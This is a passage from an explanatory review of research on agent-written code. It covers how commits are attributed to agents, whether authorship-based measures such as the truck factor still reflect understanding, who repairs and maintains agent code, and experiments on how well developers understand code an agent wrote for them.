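Precision would also rise where agents write more of the code. With the same error rates, a detector run on the example's 100 commits would flag about 40 of the 80 agent commits and one of the 20 human ones. Almost all of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the other half of the agent commits. Those would stay under people's names and remain in any measure meant to exclude agent commits.

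The detectors are also fragile because they rely mostly on message length. A typical Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, their detectors did little better than chance on Claude Code. A detector whose training data and cutoff both came from other agents' commits found only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's. Human messages are also getting longer. Detection can help a team choose which commits to look at, but a team that wants to know who or what wrote its code has to record that when the commit is made.

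### Wheeler's argument about the truck factor

Better records would solve the attribution problem, but they would not show who understands the code. Companies and researchers often estimate this from authorship too. The best-known measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project could not continue. One study of 133 popular repositories estimated that about two thirds had a truck factor of two or less.

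*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher, argues that such measures no longer work for agent-written code. They all rely on the assumption that whoever wrote the code understands it, which was usually reasonable when people typed it themselves. When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, the history looks the same whether the person studied every line or none.

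In the example, suppose the component is lost once the people credited with more than half of its commits have left. Crediting commits to the developers who commissioned them gives a truck factor of two, because Ana and Ben together have 72 per cent. Crediting them to reviewers gives a truck factor of one, because Gil alone has 60 per cent. If the sessions are the authors, the component is already lost, because all 80 have ended. These calculations use only commit credit and don't include asking anyone how the component works.

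Wheeler also rejects adjusting the weights, whether by subtracting the agent's lines, counting a commit for more if its review was thorough, or ignoring merges that happened too fast for anyone to have read the code. After any such adjustment, a developer may still have a large share of a module without understanding it, or understand it well from reading it without having any share. Wheeler concludes that a useful measure has to test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict what the system will do with a new input or to find where a change belongs.

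The essay contains no new data. It cites several signs that software measurement is under strain, including a trial by the research organisation METR. Experienced developers in the trial were about 19 per cent slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed they were about 20 per cent faster. The trial did not test whether they understood the code they had merged, and Wheeler acknowledges that none of the evidence cited measures the link between authorship and understanding.

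The old measures were already unreliable before agents. Wheeler accepts this, noting that people forget code they wrote and paste in code they never understood, but maintains that the errors were limited to edge cases. Thongtanunam and colleagues cite a study in which authorship was not strongly associated with knowledge of a module. If the link was already weak, agents may have made a poor measure worse.

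The argument against reweighting goes too far. It shows that a developer's share no longer guarantees anything about their understanding, but a statistical measure only needs the two to be related on average. Ana commissioned 30 changes to the component and Fay commissioned 2, so Ana may well know it better, because she has had to describe what she wanted and look at the result 30 times. Testing many developers would show whether this holds generally, and the essay gives no evidence that the relationship has disappeared. Review comments and time spent reading also add information about what a person did, rather than just reweighting the author field. They are imperfect evidence of understanding but could improve the estimate.

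The essay predicts that, among systems with a lot of AI-written code, those with a healthy truck factor but poor measured understanding will handle unfamiliar incidents badly, with longer repairs, more escalation and more failed first attempts. Wheeler says the argument is wrong if the truck factor still predicts these outcomes as well as it used to.

Many companies could already run part of this test, because checking whether the truck factor still predicts how incidents go needs only commit histories and incident records. The essay says nobody can run the test yet because no tool measures understanding across a whole system and team, but that rules out only the full comparison. A baseline may be harder to establish, since the essay does not show how well the truck factor predicted incidents before agents.

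For now, there is a convincing case that a person's high share of the commits in an agent-written component does not show that they understand it. The broader claim, that no adjustment could make authorship data informative, is unproven.

### Whether the defect findings apply to agents

The ownership studies covered people, so applying them to an agent requires deciding what sort of contributor it resembles.

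If an agent resembles an expert on the component, it makes sense to treat it as one author, and a component that is 80 per cent agent-written should have relatively few defects. Some evidence points this way. Khosravani and Mockus looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the commit just before the fix. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict, and two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, had also made it much less often than their shares would predict.

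The researchers call this their weakest evidence on quality, because their collection lacks many recent commits, and the commit that appeared to precede a fix was often not the one that actually did. They also counted only fixes by people. If people and agents mostly work on different files, or if agents repair much of their own code, few human fixes will follow agent commits however buggy those commits are.

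If the agent instead counts as a newcomer in every session, the component has 81 minor contributors, and the Windows results would suggest a higher risk of defects. But with one commit per session, the number of contributors is almost the same as the number of commits, so a correlation with defects might show only that busy components have more bugs. The comparison with human newcomers is also loose, since many of the minor contributors to Windows were experts on a related component. Unlike eighty human newcomers, who would bring different habits and assumptions, eighty sessions with the same model may repeat one mistake, which is a different risk from the one the studies measured.

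An agent can be a skilled programmer and still lack information about why the team rejected the same design last year. Agents also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with human ones and found that, on several measures, code quality and later maintenance varied more between agents than between agents and people. An ownership measure that treats "the agent" as one kind of author would hide those differences.

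The safest finding from human teams is that components changed by more people have more recorded defects. This may still hold when the people counted are those who commission the work. In the example, three people typed code, but six had the component changed. Dee, Eli and Fay might never have touched it if they had needed to learn it first. If the extra defects in human teams came from poor coordination, these three could add more, since each wants something from the component and may not have told the others. If the defects came from people who didn't know the component writing faulty code, an agent that writes good code might prevent many of them.

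A company that logs which session produced each commit, and who commissioned it, could test whether the number of sessions, commissioning developers or reviewers best predicts a component's failures after the next release, controlling for the component's size and activity. If the number of commissioning developers predicts failures and the number of sessions adds nothing, that would suggest the failures come from poor coordination between people, and limiting who may commission changes to a component would be worth trying.

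## Who repairs and maintains agent-written code

After a change is merged, someone has to fix its bugs, extend the code, and adapt it when the software around it changes. If agents did all of this for the code they wrote, it might matter less that the listed owner doesn't know how the code works. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether they do. One found that agents make most of the fixes to their own changes, and the other found that people make most of the later commits to files that agents created.

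### How often a merged change needs a fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests on GitHub, 6,774 from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 5,044 from humans. All came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, and from projects with at least 500 stars. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

For each merged pull request, the researchers looked for a later one that might have repaired it. The later pull request had to merge in the same project within 30 days, be labeled a fix in the dataset, and edit at least one of the same files, not counting changelogs and other files that nearly every change touches. These criteria can also match unrelated fixes to the same file, so two of the researchers read 50 of the pairs and judged whether the later change repaired a fault that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed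 on 45. The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, to classify the other 4,716 pairs. In a spot check of 60 pairs that it classified as repairs, 54 were correct.

A verified fix is a later pull request that passed this check. Most candidate fixes failed it. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9 per cent had a candidate fix but only 4.5 per cent had a verified one.

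The human data ends on 28 June 2025, so agents and people can be compared only up to that date. In that period, 3.68 per cent of merged agent pull requests (74 of 2,012) had a verified fix within a month, against 2.34 per cent of human ones (95 of 4,063), a difference of roughly 13 per thousand. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents with people within each of the 218 projects that had both, and combined the results. The odds of a fix were about 62 per cent higher after an agent's change (odds ratio 1.62, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This estimate mostly reflects Codex and Devin, because the data up to the cut-off includes only four Cursor pull requests and no verified fixes for Copilot.

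The ratio may be too high because AIDev seems to be missing many human fixes. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counts 6,618 human pull requests in AIDev, from 818 projects over six months. That is about eight per project, and popular projects usually have far more. Missing human fixes would lower the rate for human changes more than the rate for agents' changes, because people made 89 per cent of the fixes found for human changes but only 27 per cent of those found for agents' changes. If AIDev held only half of the human fixes, adding the rest would raise the two rates to roughly 4.4 and 4.7 per cent, and most of the difference would disappear. Nobody has reported what fraction of human fixes AIDev actually holds.

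Studies that used complete commit histories avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed or removed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of human ones. Within the same project, bug fixes changed or removed agents' lines at a rate 51 per cent higher than human lines (confidence interval 6 to 116 per cent).

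Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then applied a similar analysis to AIDev projects, and the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. When they relied mainly on keywords in commit messages, the correction rate was 32 per cent lower for agents' lines than for human lines. When they used language models to classify the commits, it was 37 per cent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Agents' changes probably needed fixing somewhat more often, but the evidence is weaker than the figure of 1.62 suggests.

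### Who made the fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found 263 verified fixes to agents' changes. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6 per cent of the fixes, people opened 27.4 per cent, and a different agent or another bot opened the rest. Copilot opened 95 per cent of the 40 fixes to its own changes, Devin 73 per cent of 88, and Codex 59 per cent of 125. Changes by Cursor and Claude Code had only ten fixes between them, too few to draw conclusions about either agent.

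People usually did not finish these fixes by hand. In 76 per cent of the pull requests in which an agent offered a fix, the agent made every commit. This figure excludes Codex, whose commits are usually unsigned.

The gap in the human data matters even more here. Agents' pull requests run to the end of July, while human ones stop on 28 June. All of Copilot's 40 fixes followed changes merged after late May. If Copilot broke something in mid-June, the data would include agents' repairs from the next 30 days but human repairs from only about two weeks. The 95 per cent for Copilot is therefore partly a result of these different end dates, and the overall 69.6 per cent is probably too high as well.

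Before coding agents, developers fixed about half of their own bugs, according to three studies cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Zhu and Godfrey found in 2021 that developers repaired 55.7 per cent of their own single-statement bugs. Keller and colleagues found in 2023 that developers repaired their own bugs in 46 per cent of 8,033 cases found by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of random input). Tan and colleagues found in 2022 that, of the shortcuts and other quality problems that were fixed, the people responsible for them fixed about half.

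In this study "the same agent" means the same product, so the results don't show that agents look after their code better than people do. If Ada's Codex session breaks something and a colleague's Codex session repairs it, the study counts a self-repair, which the earlier studies would not have done if the two of them had typed the code themselves. The closest human equivalent of the 69.6 per cent is the 89 per cent of fixes to human changes that came from any human.

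### Who makes the other changes

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) took up to ten agent-created files from each of 100 projects in AIDev and matched them with equal numbers of human-created files from the same projects and period, for a total of 508 files of each kind. They counted every later commit to these files, whatever its purpose, until the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

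People made 83.2 per cent of the 1,543 later commits to agent-written files, and agents made 16.8 per cent. Agents made 7.0 per cent of the later commits to human-written files. In the first month, agent-written files had about half as many commits as human-written ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month, and the difference over the whole period was about 9 per cent. Commits to agent-written files most often added features, while commits to human-written files most often fixed bugs.

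Sawada and colleagues warn that fewer changes to a file do not necessarily mean its code is better. Developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand, or hardly anyone may use what the file does. The researchers also did not control for how important a file was. Teams might keep agents away from their most critical files, which could need more attention.

In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues reached a similar figure by tracking lines of code from all five agents in 215 projects until the end of 2025. People made 87.7 per cent of the commits that changed agents' lines, or 83.7 per cent if commits that list an agent as co-author count as the agent's. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code.

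### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counted | Share by agents | Share by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 73% | 27% |
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to agent-created files | 17% | 83% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that changed agent-written lines | 12% | 88% |
| Xia and Miller | Agent-written lines changed by bug fixes | Close to half | More than half |

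The simplest explanation is that agents mostly fix bugs while people do everything else. Verified fixes are a small part of the later work on a file, so agents could make most of them and still make few of the commits. If that were the whole explanation, agents' changes to agent-written code should be bug fixes more often than people's changes. Rahman and colleagues found this only when they classified changes with keyword rules, whose labels often differed from human judgement. When they used language models, whose labels matched people's about as well as two people's labels matched each other, agents' changes to Devin's code were bug fixes less often than people's, and there was no clear difference for the other agents. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because verified fixes are a narrower category than bug fixes.

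The length of the follow-up period doesn't explain the gap either. Rahman and colleagues also counted follow-up pull requests within 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had. Agents made 25.5 per cent of the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code and 13.3 per cent of those that changed the other agents' code.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from attribution, because the studies err in opposite directions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues seem to miss many human fixes, while the studies based on commits miss agents' work. Sawada and colleagues left out Codex and identified the other agents by committer name. Earlier work by Khosravani and Mockus showed that this method finds only a small fraction of Claude Code's commits, so an unknown part of the 83 per cent attributed to people could be Claude Code's work under a developer's name.

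Rahman and colleagues' figures appear to have the same problem. Agents were credited with 166 later changes to code from Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and 151 of those were credited to Copilot, even though Codex and Copilot had contributed almost equal numbers of pull requests to the sample. Codex is unlikely to have been so inactive, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that it made 59 per cent of the fixes to its own changes. More likely, Rahman and colleagues counted its unsigned commits as human.

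The true split of fixes between humans and agents in 2025 probably lies between the extremes. Xia and Miller's near-even split is the most useful single estimate because it comes from complete histories and counts co-author lines. But they chose projects where agents had been active for at least three months, which gave agents more opportunity to make repairs than in projects that tried an agent only once.

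Xia and Miller also have the most recent data on who does the repairs, which runs to May 2026. The three other studies cover code that agents wrote before August 2025, when Copilot's agent and Codex had been available for only a few months. None of the four studies covers agents released after May 2026. Even in Xia and Miller's newer data, when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the next month was a correction were about 9 per cent higher.

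### How long agent-written code and its faults last

A team might not care who maintains agent-written code if someone soon replaces it. Rahman and colleagues tested whether that happens in *Will It Survive?* by following 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. They compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project using a hazard ratio, the rate at which agents' lines change divided by the rate for human lines.

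Agents' lines changed more slowly, with a ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). There was no difference in the first two weeks, but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65. These figures give every pull request equal weight. When every line was given equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant, because a few very large pull requests dominated the result. One of them contained 42 per cent of Devin's lines.

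In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis with different but defensible choices about how to track, count and compare lines. In the 44 versions covering Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 and was replaced sooner in one. Most of this difference came from Copilot's code. For Devin, 40 of the 44 versions showed no clear difference, but the data could not rule out a large one. There is therefore little support in these projects for the fear that agent-written code is disposable. Xia and Miller's newer data also showed no clear overall difference in how quickly lines changed, although projects varied widely. Agents' code changed faster, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

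*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis, which scans code for known problem patterns without running it, to compare code before and after 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's signature. The study found 484,366 new issues, 89 per cent of which made the code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the 464,900 issues checked against the latest version of each project, 22.7 per cent were still there.

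Older issues were about as likely to remain as newer ones: 22.8 per cent of those introduced more than nine months earlier were still there, compared with 21.3 per cent of those less than three months old. This suggests that developers either remove an issue fairly soon or leave it alone, although the age groups contain different projects and tools. The study has no comparison with human-written code, so it can't show whether 22.7 per cent is high. AI-signed commits removed slightly more minor maintenance problems than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

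In one of the study's examples, a repair introduced a new fault. Devin made a commit to Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites, that was labelled as a fix but used an undefined variable. The program would crash whenever that code ran. A maintainer corrected the error 42 days later, so a study with a 30-day window would have missed the correction.

### Why repairing code is different from answering for it

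Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe the agent as the new operational owner of its code, but only in the sense that it writes the fixes. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to explain the failure to people who can judge it, and writing a fix does not require that.

Suppose the request limiter that Ada commissioned mistakenly blocks a paying customer. Ada reads the complaint and asks the agent, in a new session, to correct the limit. The commit history shows an agent repairing its own work, but Ada decided that the behaviour was a fault, and she can tell her manager why it reached a customer. If a monitoring program instead sends the error straight to the agent and the fix merges automatically, the history could look much the same, even though nobody has explained the failure or asked whether the same mistake exists elsewhere.

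The studies of self-repair don't record who asked for each fix, but Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin had changed its own code and found that 14 continued the original job. Seven carried on with the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series of similar tasks, usually from the same requester. In these cases, a person was still giving the agent work, rather than the agent coming back to maintain its code. Only 6 of 20 similar commits by Copilot continued the original job. Both samples are small, and 12 of the Copilot commits came from one project.

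Tan and colleagues reported in 2021 that developers repaired their own quality problems mainly because they felt responsible for the code. That sense of responsibility can lead a developer to look for a second bug after fixing the first, even if nobody has complained. An agent might also look for related bugs, but only if its instructions or the task lead it to.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues suggest that developers' sense of responsibility could affect how long agent-written code lasts. A developer on the project typically starts a Copilot or Codex task and reviews the result, while a team is more likely to hand Devin a whole job. Developers may therefore take more responsibility for code from Copilot and Codex, which could explain why it needed fewer changes than Devin's. The researchers did not measure ownership, and timing could explain the difference instead, since Devin's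 code also outlasted human code among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. They plan to survey developers to find out.

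## What developers understand of code an agent wrote for them

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published *Programming as Theory Building*, an essay about the knowledge that programmers have but their code does not record. Naur argued that people who write a program build an understanding of it, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it serves, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how a requested change would fit into the existing design.

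If Ada had such a theory of her request limiter, she could say why it counts calls per minute rather than per day. If she were asked to give paying customers a higher limit, she would know whether the design already had a place for that.

Naur's main example was a compiler that a second group of programmers took over to extend. They had the source code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but they several times proposed additions that ignored what the design already offered and would have spoiled it. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simpler changes. Naur concluded that documents cannot pass on a theory, and that newcomers have to acquire it by working alongside people who have it.

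Once an agent session ends, the developer has nobody to work alongside. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) applies Naur's idea to agents and argues that developers miss the chance to build a theory of the program when they accept changes without working out how they fit. Some writers now call this kind of knowledge "code ownership". *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues) treats ownership as something AI assistants may affect alongside productivity. The newsletter RDEL, in *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, describes it as what lets a developer defend a design choice in review or quickly find out why a test fails.

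### Finding faults in generated code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had written, code they had generated with AI and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one without AI and one with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third.

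The researchers then planted faults in the code, such as a reversed condition or a number changed by one, and asked the participants to find them. Each program a participant had produced contained four faults, and a prepared solution to the third task contained five. The participants did not know in advance about this test.

| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
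| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants were 20 per cent faster with their own code than with generated code, and found 11 per cent more faults, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Oertel and colleagues did not test these differences separately, but tested the time per fault, adjusting for the task, its order and the participant's experience. It was 21.7 per cent lower for people's own code than for generated code, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 per cent, so the real advantage could be very small. The difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer. Participants took about half as long per fault with code they had prompted for, checked and got working as with unseen code.

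Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they found 59 per cent of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in generated code. Someone who remembers typing "less than" can spot a "less than or equal to" without thinking about what the program does, and Naur would not have counted that memory as a theory of the program. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that people who rated their understanding of the code higher also found faults faster.

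For tasks this small, the chat assistant cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the later search for faults took only half a minute longer. But a developer saves the programming time once and may have to return to the code many times, and a single missed fault can take up more than the ten minutes saved.

The assistant was also modest by 2026 standards. It ran on Qwen3-32B, which the researchers hosted themselves, with reasoning mode switched off. It failed one of the three tasks in all ten trial runs when given only the description. Participants who used the assistant for that task probably had to work through its mistakes, which may have taught them something. Users of a stronger model would have less to repair and might learn less. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that a stronger model could instead make code easier to follow by writing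 it closer to what developers expect.

### Learning a library and changing an existing program

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the engineers knew the library. One group coded by hand, and the other used an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Shen and Tamkin told both groups beforehand that a quiz would follow.

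The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The engineers who coded by hand ran into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving them was good practice. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz measured how well people had learned Trio, so it is better evidence of skill than of knowledge of a particular program.

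Two other experiments used existing programs and found no overall loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a 3,818-line sports application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. Their code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 automated tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. They scored 52 per cent on questions about the application without Copilot and 48 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

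With 15 people, that result can't rule out a real effect in either direction. The fixed order also complicates the comparison, because the students already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their second score. Either Copilot cancelled out the benefit of the extra half hour of practice, or that practice helped little, or the students were getting tired.

The second experiment, by Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), had 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. But participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and they struggled to explain what they had done or apply it to a new task. The experimenters did not assign anyone to work that way, so those who did may have been weaker programmers to begin with.

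### A coding agent compared with a chatbot

None of those experiments tested a coding agent that did the whole job. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general hints and snippets a few lines long, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

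Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program without access to it. In three, they saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their program. Chatbot users were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for agent users. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of their code was for (63 against 86 per cent), and somewhat worse at identifying the names of functions and page elements they had used (70 against 79 per cent). But the two groups scored about the same when asked what would happen if a given line changed (74 and 75 per cent). Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that students can learn how a page behaves without learning the code behind it.

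Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, including a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did about as well as the other group. A statistical model suggested that agent users benefited from starting with more complete programs but were held back by understanding them less well, and that these two effects cancelled out. This explanation is less certain than the comprehension scores, because the researchers could randomly assign the tool but not how well each student understood the code.

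In both groups, the students' background knowledge predicted how well they understood their programs. It also predicted how well the first version worked among chatbot users, but not among agent users, nearly all of whom produced a good one. A manager who sees only the working page would therefore learn little about what an agent user knows.

### Where the experiments agree

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also found a clear gap. In this experiment, 29 students wrote C programs with ChatGPT and 26 without it, and two days later they tried to recall a line of their submitted code. The table compares the result with those of the other experiments. The comparison group in Balepur and colleagues' experiment used the restricted chatbot, and the other comparison figures are for work without AI.

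| Experiment | Measure | With AI or agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Recognising own code | 59% | 96% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Accurately recalling a line after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new library | 50% | 67% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Finding planted faults | 80% | 88.5% |
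| Qiao and colleagues | Questions about an existing program | 48% | 52% |

The results conflict less than they appear to. The largest gaps are in remembering the text of one's own code, where people who typed it have an advantage. In the two experiments without an overall gap, the questions were about programs that other people had written. None of the students had written the sports application, so they had no author's knowledge of it to lose by using Copilot.

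Time spent with the code may explain some of the difference. On one of the C tasks, students without ChatGPT worked for almost twice as long as those with it, and people writing by hand also spent much longer in Oertel and colleagues' experiment. But Shen and Tamkin's two groups took nearly the same time, and the AI group still scored 17 points lower. Several people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant, so how people use the time probably matters too.

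Being unable to recognise a line is a small problem for a code owner, who can simply open the file. The weaker scores on finding errors and explaining a function's purpose matter more, because an owner needs both abilities during an outage. The tests by Oertel, Qiao and Balepur and their colleagues hardly covered Naur's second ability, justifying why the code is built one way and not another, which an owner must do when someone questions a decision.

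### Ways of working that went with better understanding

People who used the same tool reached very different levels of understanding. Qiao and colleagues split their 15 students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group and examined their screen recordings. After writing or inserting code, the higher-scoring students went back to look at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also spent about twice the share of the session writing code.

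The lower-scoring students spent 24 per cent of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8 per cent for the higher-scoring group. Checking how a change fitted into the program seems to have been more useful than reading Copilot's explanation of it.

Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through by sending the next request averaged 62 per cent. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions before giving them to the agent also did better. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who pasted in the task description and kept most of the generated lines took longer to find each fault.

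Evidence is mixed on whether developers understand code better when they ask the agent to explain it. Shen and Tamkin found that 12 engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions or had it explain its code averaged at least 65 per cent on the quiz, about the same as people who coded by hand. Another 12, who relied on it to write or debug the code, averaged under 40 per cent. But among Balepur and colleagues' students, the six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64 per cent on comprehension, slightly below those who copied out the requirements. These students may have asked for explanations because they were already confused, while the engineers were trying to learn.

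These are all associations, mostly among small groups, and better programmers may simply check more. The students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment. Balepur and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for those scores, but they call the analysis exploratory.

Chou and colleagues tested whether a live diagram of a program's main parts and their connections helps developers understand code written by an agent. They randomly assigned eight developers to work with a coding agent through a chat window and eight to use the same agent plus the diagram. Both groups finished three tasks that built on one another and had similar main comprehension scores. The diagram group understood more about how the parts related but found the work more mentally demanding. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit.

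### Comprehension debt

Developers have begun to call this kind of missing knowledge comprehension debt or cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands about some software and what they need to understand for their present or future work on it. The size of the debt therefore depends on the work ahead. Ada doesn't need to understand a script she will run once and delete, but she needs to understand much of the request limiter if she has to repair it at night.

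A developer can have comprehension debt when their team does not. If Ada can't explain the limiter but her reviewer can, only Ada has the debt. The team has it too if the reviewer approved the code without fully understanding it, or later forgets how it works or leaves.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, which is mainly about teams, Storey (2026) distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of the system. Intent debt is the lack of a written record of the system's goals and the reasons behind it, which agents need as much as people do. An agent can clean up messy code, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. A team with excellent records that nobody has read would have cognitive debt without intent debt.

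Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and online discussions, and found that practitioners describe a gap in developers' understanding that grows unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. People discover it when they have to change or explain the code. This is less deliberate than the choice that the word "debt" implies, as when a team knowingly ships rough code to meet a deadline. The practitioners blame fast code generation, shallow reviews and pressure to deliver, and they report harder debugging and knowledge scattered across the team.

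In the experiments, however, Balepur and colleagues' students rated their understanding roughly in line with their scores, as did Oertel and colleagues' participants. Both accounts could be right. A developer may know that she has not followed a piece of code, while her team doesn't know because nobody asked. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants said of some generated code that the tests passed and the rest was "a problem for my future self".

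The 76 sources can't show how common the problem is, because Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding". That search would miss a team that had used agents for a year and still understood its code. The researchers also note that many of the accounts were written in response to an earlier post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concern among people who build coding agents, many of whom use agents to do so. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners, 15 of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. One of the six main challenges they identified was comprehension debt, which built up as agents added code faster than developers could review and understand it.

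Some of these practitioners propose avoiding the debt instead of reducing it later. They would keep the specification, the tests and the surrounding infrastructure, and have an agent regenerate the code when it needs to change. Nobody would have to understand a particular version of the code, though someone would still need to know what the program is for and whether the specification is right, which is a large part of Naur's theory. The plan also depends on good tests, and the same study reports that teams sometimes treat a test as the standard of correctness just because it exists.

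### What nobody has measured

No study described here followed professional developers for months to see how well they understood a large system that agents had mostly written. The experiments lasted a few hours at most, apart from short follow-up tests. The largest program with a stated size had 3,818 lines, and the typical agent user in Balepur and colleagues' experiment had a main file of 125 lines. Many participants were students. The agent in the Balepur experiment ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) used Claude Code and recruited people who work with agents every week, but gave them only 25 minutes per task.

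The gap could be wider in real work. A student who has not read a 125-line program can go back and read it. This is harder for an engineer who merges that much code every hour, and each change she has not followed makes the next one harder to judge.

The gap in understanding could also be narrower, because owners have a reason to learn their code. Only 16 per cent of Balepur and colleagues' students expected to have to extend their program, and Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment. They cite a study by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people remembered less when they handed part of a task to a tool, but the loss almost disappeared if they knew a memory test was coming. If that applies to code, telling developers that they will have to explain an agent's work might give them much of the understanding they used to get from writing it. Shen and Tamkin's result casts doubt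 on this, because their engineers knew about the quiz and the AI group still did worse. But the engineers had also been encouraged to work as fast as possible, as many developers are.

Owners can also ask an agent for help when something breaks. Oertel et al. and Balepur et al. tested what people knew without that help, which is the right test for an outage that also takes down the AI service. For an ordinary failure, it would be more useful to know how long an owner with an agent takes to find the cause, and how often they settle on a wrong explanation.

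## How knowledge of code is lost

Ada will probably know less about her request limiter six months after it merges, however well she understands it at the time. She may forget how it works, colleagues and agents may change it, or she may leave the company and take her knowledge with her. Researchers have studied all three kinds of loss in human teams, mostly before coding agents existed.

### Forgetting

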